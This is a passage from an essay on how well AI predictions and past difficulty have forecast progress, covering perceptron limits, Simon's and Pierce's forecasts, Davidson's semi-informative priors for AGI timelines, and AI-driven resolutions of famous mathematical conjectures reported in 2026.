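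Rosenblatt's perceptron could learn, but only how much weight to give to tests that its builders had already fixed. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, defined it as a machine that answers yes to an image X when

α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(X) + α<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>(X) + … > θ

Each φ is a simple test of the image that gives 0 or 1, each α is an adjustable weight, and θ is a threshold. The machine adds up the weights of the tests that give 1 and compares the total with θ.

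The standard example of something this machine cannot do is "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. Suppose the machine has two inputs, A and B, with weights a and b, and each test looks at only one input. The machine must satisfy four conditions.

| A | B | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | a > θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | b > θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | a + b ≤ θ |

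Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Under the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and a + b is greater than θ. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

Adding one more layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 when A + B > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on. Another outputs 1 when A + B > 1.5, meaning both are on. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens in exactly the two middle rows of the table.

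Minsky and Papert used the same reasoning on images. They asked whether a perceptron can detect that a figure is all in one piece if each of its tests covers only a small area. They drew a long figure in separate parts. Changing either end joins the parts, but changing both ends separates them again. No single test covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. If each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together must do so too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the doubly changed figure as being in one piece. Tests that cover more of the image can avoid this error, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points.

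They also described the results of perhaps a hundred research groups. Perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks became harder. Larger machines and more running time usually didn't help much, which is what we would expect if the method itself had reached its limit.

The theorem applies to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, not to networks whose middle layers also learn. The book's view of multilayer machines was an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. According to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the theorems were correct, but AI researchers' interpretation of them led to the near-complete abandonment of neural networks for over a decade.

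Pessimism about larger networks had some basis in 1969, because nobody had a practical way to train the middle layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train them. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio then built networks at Bell Laboratories that read handwritten characters, and US banks used the technique to process cheques. But according to IEEE Spectrum, there was not enough digital data in the world to train networks for most other uses.

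The internet later supplied the data, and chips designed for video games supplied the computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Almost every competitor used a neural network the following year. By 2017 many competitors had error rates of about 5 percent, and the organisers ended the contest.

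AlexNet met Selfridge and Neisser's standard because it found its own features. Researchers lacked a suitable method for image recognition until the late 1980s, and then waited more than twenty years for the data and computing power it needed. Models in 2026 can describe most photographs and read difficult handwriting, but carefully chosen changes that a person would hardly notice can still make a network misclassify an image.

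### How far off Simon was

Simon set a deadline of November 1967 for his four predictions, so it is possible to work out how late each was.

| Prediction | Year it came true | Years late | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | 30 | 4 |
| Important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, otherwise 2026 at the latest | 29 to 59 | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | 1997 on a generous reading, otherwise undecided | 30 or more | 4 or more |
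| Most psychological theories in the form of programs | Not by 2026 | At least 59 | At least 6.9 |

The 1996 date for the theorem refers to McCune's proof. His result was new and people had tried hard to prove it, but unlike the Riemann hypothesis, it was not one that many mathematicians outside the subject would have called important.

The music date comes from a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon. The audience heard pieces by Bach, a music professor and David Cope's program, and mistook the program's piece for the Bach. But Simon had specified critics rather than an audience, and the program was imitating a composer whose work was already highly valued.

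Psychologists use computer models, but most of their theories are still verbal or statistical. Someone who counted any theory that describes the mind as processing information might say Simon was right decades ago, but that is hard to accept because he said "most."

*A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon admitted he was wrong about chess by a factor of four. If he had said forty years instead of ten, his first three predictions would have been right on the generous readings. He may have meant the predictions partly as targets. An acquaintance quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalls him saying that such predictions were important because they galvanised the field. If they were partly targets, people should have trusted the dates less.

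### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was not on Dreyfus's list, and its outcome is already known, so it counts for less as evidence. It is still useful because an expert gave a clear reason for giving up on it. John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Laboratories who had chaired the ALPAC committee, published the letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" in 1969. He wrote in the summary, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was severely limited.

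Pierce's reason resembled Bar-Hillel's. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Listeners hear only part of what people say and guess the rest. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require a machine with a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research, and Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it a few years later.

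The best programs of 1969 could recognise about 100 words with 95 percent accuracy. At that rate, a program would get every word of a ten-word sentence right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Supporters replied to Pierce that nobody yet knew how much speech a program could transcribe without understanding it.

The answer turned out to be a great deal. From the 1970s, researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University treated recognition as a problem in probability. Their programs chose the words for which

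P(sound | words) × P(words)

was largest. The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound. The second measures how likely people are to say them, which a program can estimate by counting word sequences in a large collection of text. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but the first is far more common. Simple counts therefore provided some of the guesswork that Pierce thought required intelligence.

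He was also wrong about limited uses of speech recognition. A telephone system that recognised just five key phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card", was handling billions of calls a year, according to IEEE ICASSP (2005). The same assessment found that people still recognised speech better than machines did. Neural networks closed most of the remaining gap, and in 2016 Microsoft reported a system that matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations.

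Pierce's forecast was good, since 47 years is "far away". But his explanation was mostly wrong, because the 2016 system had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence. Overlapping voices, heavy noise and unfamiliar accents do still cause more errors, as his argument would suggest.

### Driverless cars

In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and no entrant covered even 8 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. This rapid progress encouraged bold promises. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, did not open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

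Driving on a clear road is the easy 80 percent in Bar-Hillel's sense. Most of the remaining work concerned events that are individually rare but that a large fleet meets every day. Engineers made progress with better sensors, detailed maps, neural networks and experience from many millions of miles of driving.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune. The company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That month California barred its cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. These mistakes don't show that a machine cannot drive, but the service is still limited to places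 the company has prepared for, while Brin's listeners could reasonably have expected a car that goes anywhere.

### Which barrier each problem had

The best evidence of what kind of barrier researchers faced is what removed it. Some cases remain disputed because methods and resources changed at the same time. The table lists immature theory only as McCarthy's interpretation of chess, because researchers did not have to wait for a theory of intelligence in any of these cases.

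| Case | When machines met the standard | Main barrier | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Limit of means | Yes. McCarthy would say immature theory |
| Go | 2016 | Limit of a method | Partly. Training also needed recent hardware |
| Theorem proving | 1996 or 2026 | Limit of a method | Yes. Language models also needed far more computing power and data |
| Translation | During the 2010s and 2020s, for many texts | Limits of method and of means | Yes. Bar-Hillel's standard allows no exceptions |
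| Exclusive or, on a perceptron whose tests each see one input | Never | Intrinsic limit for that machine, limit of a method for neural networks | No. The proof settles it |
| Image recognition | 2012 | Limit of a method until 1986, then limit of means | Partly. Networks also improved after 1986 |
| Speech recognition | 2016, for telephone conversations | Limits of method and of means | Yes. Pierce blamed a lack of intelligence |
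| Driverless cars | 2020 for restricted service, not yet for all roads | Forecaster's error | Yes. Unusual situations may need a better method |

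## How much a run of failures should lower the probability of success

Machines have now met the old standards for most of these problems, but nobody has built AGI in seventy years of trying. Probability theory can show how much those failures should lower someone's estimate of the chance of success. The amount depends mainly on what they expected before the attempts began.

### Searching a desk for a lost letter

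*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search simple enough that its probabilities can be calculated exactly. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80 percent chance that it is in your desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing.

The easiest way to solve the problem is to imagine a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. The letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten, so the chance that it is in one you can open is 80 percent, as before. After you have opened i drawers and found them empty, 10 − i drawers remain, and you can open 8 − i of them. The chance that the rest of the search will succeed is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that the next drawer you open holds the letter is 1/(10 − i).

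| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these changing chances hope functions. Long-term hope falls with every failure while short-term hope rises, so a person can reasonably lose faith in a search and still want to open one more drawer. Benkert and Letina (2024) reach a related conclusion about research in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*. In their model, a researcher chooses in each period which of several projects to invest in, and at most one can succeed. A search worth starting there is worth continuing until the innovation is found, so the researcher may never stop.

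The result changes if the searcher is certain of success or forgets what she has tried. In a story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. He remains sure as he finds empty busts, and each one makes him more confident that the pearl is in the next. A researcher who was sure that one of a few known methods would produce AGI would also become more confident in the next method after each failure, but only because she was certain at the start.

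An absent-minded professor, on the other hand, may open the same drawer twice. With each fruitless look, both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance of finding it on the next look fall. After seven looks, the first is 61 percent and the second is less than 8 percent. A field that keeps trying variants of one failed method, as the alchemists did, is in the same position.

People are bad at judging such cases by intuition. Of 61 students who answered questions about the desk and a similar problem about a late bus, only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and none calculated the right numbers. Many thought the original figure could not change. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" When the researchers gave 54 other students the version with locked drawers, 18 solved it, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.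 Short exercises with students do not show how experts judge a real field, but they do suggest that strong intuitions about what decades of failure mean are worth checking with arithmetic.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Nobody knows how many drawers there are in AI research, so a better model is a weighted coin tossed once a year. AGI arrives the first time the coin lands heads, and the chance of heads is unknown. Muehlhauser used this model in a 2012 paper with Anna Salamon, which the online edition of the chapter by Falk and colleagues quotes. If the chance of heads were 10 percent a year, the probability of 56 years without AGI would be only about 0.3 percent. If it were 1 percent, 56 such years would be slightly more likely than not. The failures are therefore strong evidence that AGI was not easy, but they barely help us distinguish a coin that takes 200 years on average to land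 heads from one that takes two million.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to learn about such a coin from its results. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that, before the first day, every probability of sunrise from 0 to 1 was equally likely. His rule of succession then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next sunrise. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

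For AGI, the repeated event is failure. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2020 gives 64 failed years, so the chance that the next year fails too is 65/66. The chance that all of the 16 years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80

which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explains what is wrong with this figure. Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within one year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds so fast, and even Minsky thought it could take a generation. The rule's answer also changes if one counts in months instead of years, which raises the ten-year chance to 99 percent.

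### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of imaginary observations but let the forecaster choose them. His version needs four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success one would have given to the first year, or other unit, of effort before seeing any result. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is the number of imaginary successes. The more there are, the more firmly the forecaster holds to the first estimate when failures come in.
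- The start time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition is the unit of effort, such as a year or a doubling of computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (X + n/v)

Suppose someone puts the probability of success at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate drops to 1/150. With ten, it drops only to 1/105. With 0.1 virtual successes, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson thought was far too large a change. He preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

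The case of one virtual success is simple enough to work by hand. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability (X − 1 + n)/(X + n), the one after that with probability (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance of no success in the next m trials is

(X − 1 + n) / (X − 1 + n + m)

Setting X = 2, n = 64 and m = 16 gives Laplace's 65/81 again. Davidson's preferred value for AGI was X = 300, which implies even odds of success within 299 years. With that value, the formula gives a 363/379 chance of continued failure, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2 percent. Without the 64 years of failure, the chance over 16 years would be 5.1 percent, so the failures lower the estimate by less than one percentage point.

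### When failures suggest that the goal is impossible

So far the calculation assumes that AGI is possible and will arrive if people try for long enough. Dreyfus's question was whether it can arrive at all. To include that possibility, suppose that in 1956 someone gave a probability q to AGI being impossible. An impossible goal is certain to produce n failures, while a possible one produces them with probability (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n). By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is impossible becomes

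q / (q + (1 − q) × (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n))

The table uses q = 10 percent and the 64 failures up to 2020.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 16 years, before any failures | The same after 64 failures | Probability that AGI is impossible after 64 failures | Overall chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 88% | 2.4% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 15% | 7.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 12% | 3.7% |
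| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.3% |

The second and third columns assume that AGI is possible, and the last one drops that assumption.

The same record of failures raises one person's probability of an intrinsic limit from 10 percent to 88 percent, and another's from 10 percent to only 12 percent. It is strong evidence of such a limit only for someone who had expected success almost at once. The person in the table who started out most hopeful ends up less hopeful about 2036 than the person who started at 1/300, because after so many failures he is nearly convinced that the goal is out of reach.

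Dreyfus measured AI's failures against the researchers' own hopes, which was a fair way to argue with them. Someone who held those hopes should have been surprised by the results and taken the idea of a limit more seriously. But the argument has little force for a reader who never shared the hopes. Even for an optimist, a few years of failure were weak evidence. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years and a 10 percent chance that it was impossible. They should have raised the second figure to only 17 percent by 1965, when Dreyfus wrote that AI was near its limit. By 2020 it would have reached 45 percent.

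Dreyfus relied on a pattern of early success followed by a slowdown, and offered an explanation of what programs lacked, as well as counting the years. His case depends on the pattern and the explanation, because the length of the record adds so little.

Alchemy can be used to check the formula. An alchemist in 1600 had about 1,300 years of failure to consider. If he had started with a 1/300 chance of success a year and a 10 percent probability that success was impossible, he should have ended up with a 37 percent probability that nobody could ever make gold from another metal. He should also have seen an 11 percent chance of success within the next 340 years, which is about how long physicists took to do it. That much doubt is sensible for someone who did not know about atomic nuclei, and it is far from certainty that making gold was impossible. Davidson would start the alchemist with a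 higher probability of impossibility, because nature offered no example of lead turning into gold, whereas human beings show that general intelligence is possible.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, but we cannot estimate it from the record of failure. Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

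| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | About 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on a hopeful one |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Perhaps ten such efforts, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
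| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The rate at which mathematicians have settled them | About 1/170 |

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The first class, which he found the most informative, contains only successes. He lowered his estimate to allow for that, but he had no count of comparable failures on which to base the size of the reduction.

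Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objects to part of Davidson's case against the rule. Davidson imagines someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for one more month, which is silly because most buildings last much longer. Issawiki answers that anyone who knows about other buildings should use that knowledge, and that the guess would be reasonable for someone who had never seen a building before. This is close to Davidson's own point, which is that AGI is not the first ambitious project anyone has seen, even if it is unlike the others.

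### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow machines, so it is odd to give it the same weight as a year in 2020. Davidson therefore tried other definitions of a trial, including a 1 percent increase in the total number of years that all AI researchers have worked. He estimated that the number of AI researchers grew by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 failures become 159, the 16 remaining chances become 40, and the formula gives a probability of 8 percent by 2036.

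In the other version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Using doublings gives the same results if one adjusts the first-trial probability to match. To find that probability, Davidson had to estimate how many doublings of computing equal one doubling of research. He used an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed score 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated five doublings of computing as equal to one doubling of research. This makes each doubling of computing equal to a little over three ordinary years.

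By his figures, the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, from the amount one dollar could buy to the amount used to train GPT-3. If developers spent up to $100 million on a training run, he expected about 11 more doublings by 2036, which gives about a 7 percent chance of AGI by then. If they spent up to $100 billion, he expected about 21, which gives about a 12 percent chance.

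When computing is the unit, its fast growth adds chances of success in the coming years, but it also adds chances that have already failed. The estimate rises most when someone has a reason to ignore the early failures. Suppose AGI was impossible until a training run used about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which Davidson took as the work a human brain does in two weeks. Nearly all the failures before 2020 are then uninformative, just as failing to reach the moon by balloon is no evidence that rockets will fail. This assumption takes the view that the computers were too small and turns it into a later date from which to start counting failures. Davidson averaged several estimates based on computing, some of which start this late, and arrived at 15 percent.

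His summary table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 under different assumptions.

| Unit of effort | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

People have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. When Davidson started the count then and weighted each year by its technological progress, the central estimate fell only from 4.2 percent to 3.1 percent. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials. Counting every year as a full trial would have cut the estimate to 0.2 percent.

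To get a single figure, he gave each of the three units a 30 percent weight and put the other 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would have been likely by 2020. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) judged that the choice of reference classes and the use of units other than years affected this result most. It agreed with Davidson that the failures so far were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

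Davidson made his estimate in 2021, and his cautious assumption about growth in computing soon proved too low. The computing used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was nearly 11 doublings above that used for GPT-3, about as many doublings as he had allowed for the whole period to 2036. Those doublings did not produce AGI, so they count as further failures, but on his central figures they only reduce the chance that the next doubling succeeds from 0.66 percent to 0.62 percent.

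### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) approached the same question by asking how hard a problem is. He considered one-off problems, such as fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers, and superintelligent machines, whose difficulty people may not know even to within a factor of ten. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he assumed that people solve each problem once they have put in a certain amount of effort, and not before.

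If someone has no idea of the scale, it is reasonable to treat a threshold between 10 and 100 units of effort as about equally likely as one between 100 and 1,000. When x is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Every doubling of total effort within this range therefore has the same chance of success, as judged at the start. The tenth year of work has a much higher chance of success than the hundredth, because it increases the total effort by a much larger proportion.

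If people reach z without success, they can rule out every threshold up to z and spread the probability over the rest. The chance of success by some later amount w becomes log(w/z)/log(y/z). Suppose AGI needs between 10 and 10,000 years of steady effort. At the start, each doubling has a 10 percent chance of success. After 64 years of failure, the chance is 14 percent for the next doubling and 4.4 percent for the next 16 years, close to Davidson's figure. With an upper limit of 1,000 years, the 16-year chance would be 8 percent.

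In this model, as with the desk, failures raise the chance that the next stage of the search will succeed, because the searcher knows where the search must end. Davidson's formula has no upper limit, so each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. Failures that would discourage other forecasters should therefore encourage one who is confident that some amount of effort would be enough. Davidson recommended a model like Cotton-Barratt's for anyone with such an upper limit. One candidate is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals during evolution, which he put at 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Allowing a 20 percent chance that even this would not be enough, he calculated a probability of 15 to 29 percent by 2036.

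Cotton-Barratt presented his model as a rough starting point. It gives poor estimates when people know more about a problem than it assumes, for instance that a slow but certain method exists, and it needs an adjustment for problems that may have no solution.

### Objections to treating research as repeated trials

Davidson's basic model makes the first year, 1957, the most promising for AGI, though researchers had hardly begun and had practically no chance of succeeding then. He agreed that this was unrealistic and tried a version in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, each with its own unknown difficulty. In that version, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. He adjusted each version to give the same 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2 percent with one task, 5.4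 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The estimate rises because the model moves probability away from the early years, and because it treats the number of tasks already finished as uncertain.

If a forecaster knows that three independent tasks remain unsolved after 64 years, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 is below 1 percent, even on Laplace's generous assumptions. But independence is doubtful, because one method can solve several tasks at around the same time. Translation, describing photographs and proving theorems looked like separate problems in 1965, and training large neural networks has since led to progress on all of them.

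Others object that the first-trial probability is a guess. Davidson said so too, and his forecast of 8 percent is only as reliable as that guess. His conclusion about the effect of failure is more reliable, because it holds across the whole range of first-trial probabilities he considers. The failures reduce the estimate by about a third if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and hardly at all if it is 1/1,000. Anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 therefore needs a reason other than the 64 years of failure.

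Davidson rejected high first-trial probabilities partly because, after 64 failures, they lead to what he considered an implausibly large belief that AGI is impossible. But a first-trial probability should describe what someone would have thought before seeing the results. If forecasters lower it because they dislike what the results then imply, they reduce how much the failures can change their forecast. Davidson's reference classes gave him independent reasons for low values, so the range does not depend on this argument. Still, he chose it knowing that AI had failed for decades, and it is hard to be sure that this knowledge did not influence him.

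The most serious objection is that the model ignores partial progress. Its only input about results is that AGI does not yet exist, so it gives the same probability whether the field can play tic-tac-toe or prove major theorems. Davidson left out such evidence deliberately. He was asking what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only yearly reports on the amount of research and computing, and on whether AGI existed. He meant the answer as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and he accepted that the model is of little use when people can measure their progress. Chess programmers could do that with Elo ratings, so in 1990 extending the trend in ratings would have made more sense than counting the years since Simon's prediction.

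AGI has no such rating. Cotton-Barratt explains that solving part of a problem can exaggerate how close the solution is, because one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about translation programs that settled 80 percent of the words.

Davidson offered one way to include what people knew about AI in 2021. Someone who was sure that AGI was more than a few years beyond the systems of that time could count the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. Those years have now passed without AGI, so his central assumptions imply roughly 4.6 percent for a person still in isolation. That would be a poor forecast for anyone who has seen what AI systems learned to do in those five years.

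## How well past difficulty has predicted later difficulty

Davidson's isolated forecaster knows only that AGI does not exist yet. Other people also know how long various hard problems stayed unsolved and how often earlier AI forecasts were wrong. Mathematics has the best record of hard problems, because mathematicians usually write down when a question was posed and answered. Several researchers have collected AI forecasts that gave dates, and enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts.

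### How long conjectures used to stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think may be true but have not proved. For AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), researchers listed conjectures that they found on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when people had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. They could not simply average the waits, because a conjecture that is still open has no final wait, and leaving such cases out would make conjectures look easier than they are. They used a standard method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share still open at age t as

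S(t) = (1 − d<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − d<sub>2</sub>/n<sub>2</sub>) × …

The product has one factor for each age, up to t, at which someone resolved a conjecture. In each factor, n is the number of conjectures known to have been open just before that age, and d is the number resolved at that age. Suppose ten conjectures reach age 20 and someone resolves one of them then, leaving 9/10 open. Two of the nine are only 30 years old today, so they drop out of the count after that age. If someone resolves one of the other seven at age 40, the share still open becomes 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent.

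The time that notable conjectures stayed open fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so half were still open after 100 years and a quarter after 200. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 0.7 percent chance of being settled in any given year and a 6.7 percent chance in any given decade.

If the exponential curve is right, how long a famous problem had gone unsolved did not predict how much longer it would take to solve. A conjecture that had been open for 150 years was as likely to be solved in the next decade as one that had been open for 20. This is odd, because mathematicians should solve the easy problems first, so the chance should shrink with age. Perhaps better tools made up for the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. The pattern could also come from the sample, which has too few easy problems because people seldom remember a conjecture that was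 proved within a year. AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distort the result.

### The problems that fell in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By early 2026, AI systems were solving some of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, most of them minor. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted one of his best-known conjectures. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he had conjectured by using algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from the geometry of the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to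 the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)).

Larger results followed every few weeks. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, refuted the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a certain kind of formula for moving points around can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. According to Fortune (2026), the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. In August OpenAI's model Astra settled or advanced ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, the computing for all ten would have cost about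 $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. On 20 November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

These are the most striking cases, so they cannot show how typical such results are. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

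AI Impacts' half-life gives a rough idea of how unusual this is. At 0.7 percent a year, mathematicians would be expected to settle about a third of a problem out of 100 in six months, so the actual rate was about ninety times as high. One sample came from Wikipedia and the other from counts of mentions, but no plausible difference between them would produce a factor of ninety.

### The October release

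A success rate also requires a count of failures. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems and reported that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9 percent.

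Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. The released papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. Of all the problems, 42 percent have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for the public.

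One paper proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that range they could rule out only a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that the real parts all lie in the range from 1/8 to 7/8. The number theorist Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The full proof came 45 days after the release.

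Only 78 of the 372 AI results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples, which can take just one lucky guess to find. djbinder found the same share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, while counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### Whether older and more famous problems resisted more

The October results suggest that past difficulty did not predict later difficulty for the model, which seems to have done better on the problems that had defeated the most people. They include results on 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by importance. The model's success rate was therefore at least 18 percent on these problems, compared with at most 8 percent on the rest.

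This comparison has weaknesses. The ranking measures importance rather than difficulty, and language models produced it by comparing problems in pairs. Famous problems also have more special cases that a model can settle, and ProofAtlas listed 243 of the 500 as open with some cases solved. OpenAI chose which problems to attempt. Still, djbinder's list includes only the most-discussed problems and counts only resolutions, and almost a third of those problems were resolved, so famous problems were not much less likely to be resolved.

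Age gave little protection either, judging by a few well-known problems.

| Problem | Open since | Outcome in 2026 | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved in November | 167 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Refuted in July | 87 |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Refuted in May | 80 |
| P versus NP | 1971 | Still open in early December | 55 |
| Improving the general limit on how densely spheres pack in high dimensions | 1978 | Improved in August | 48 |
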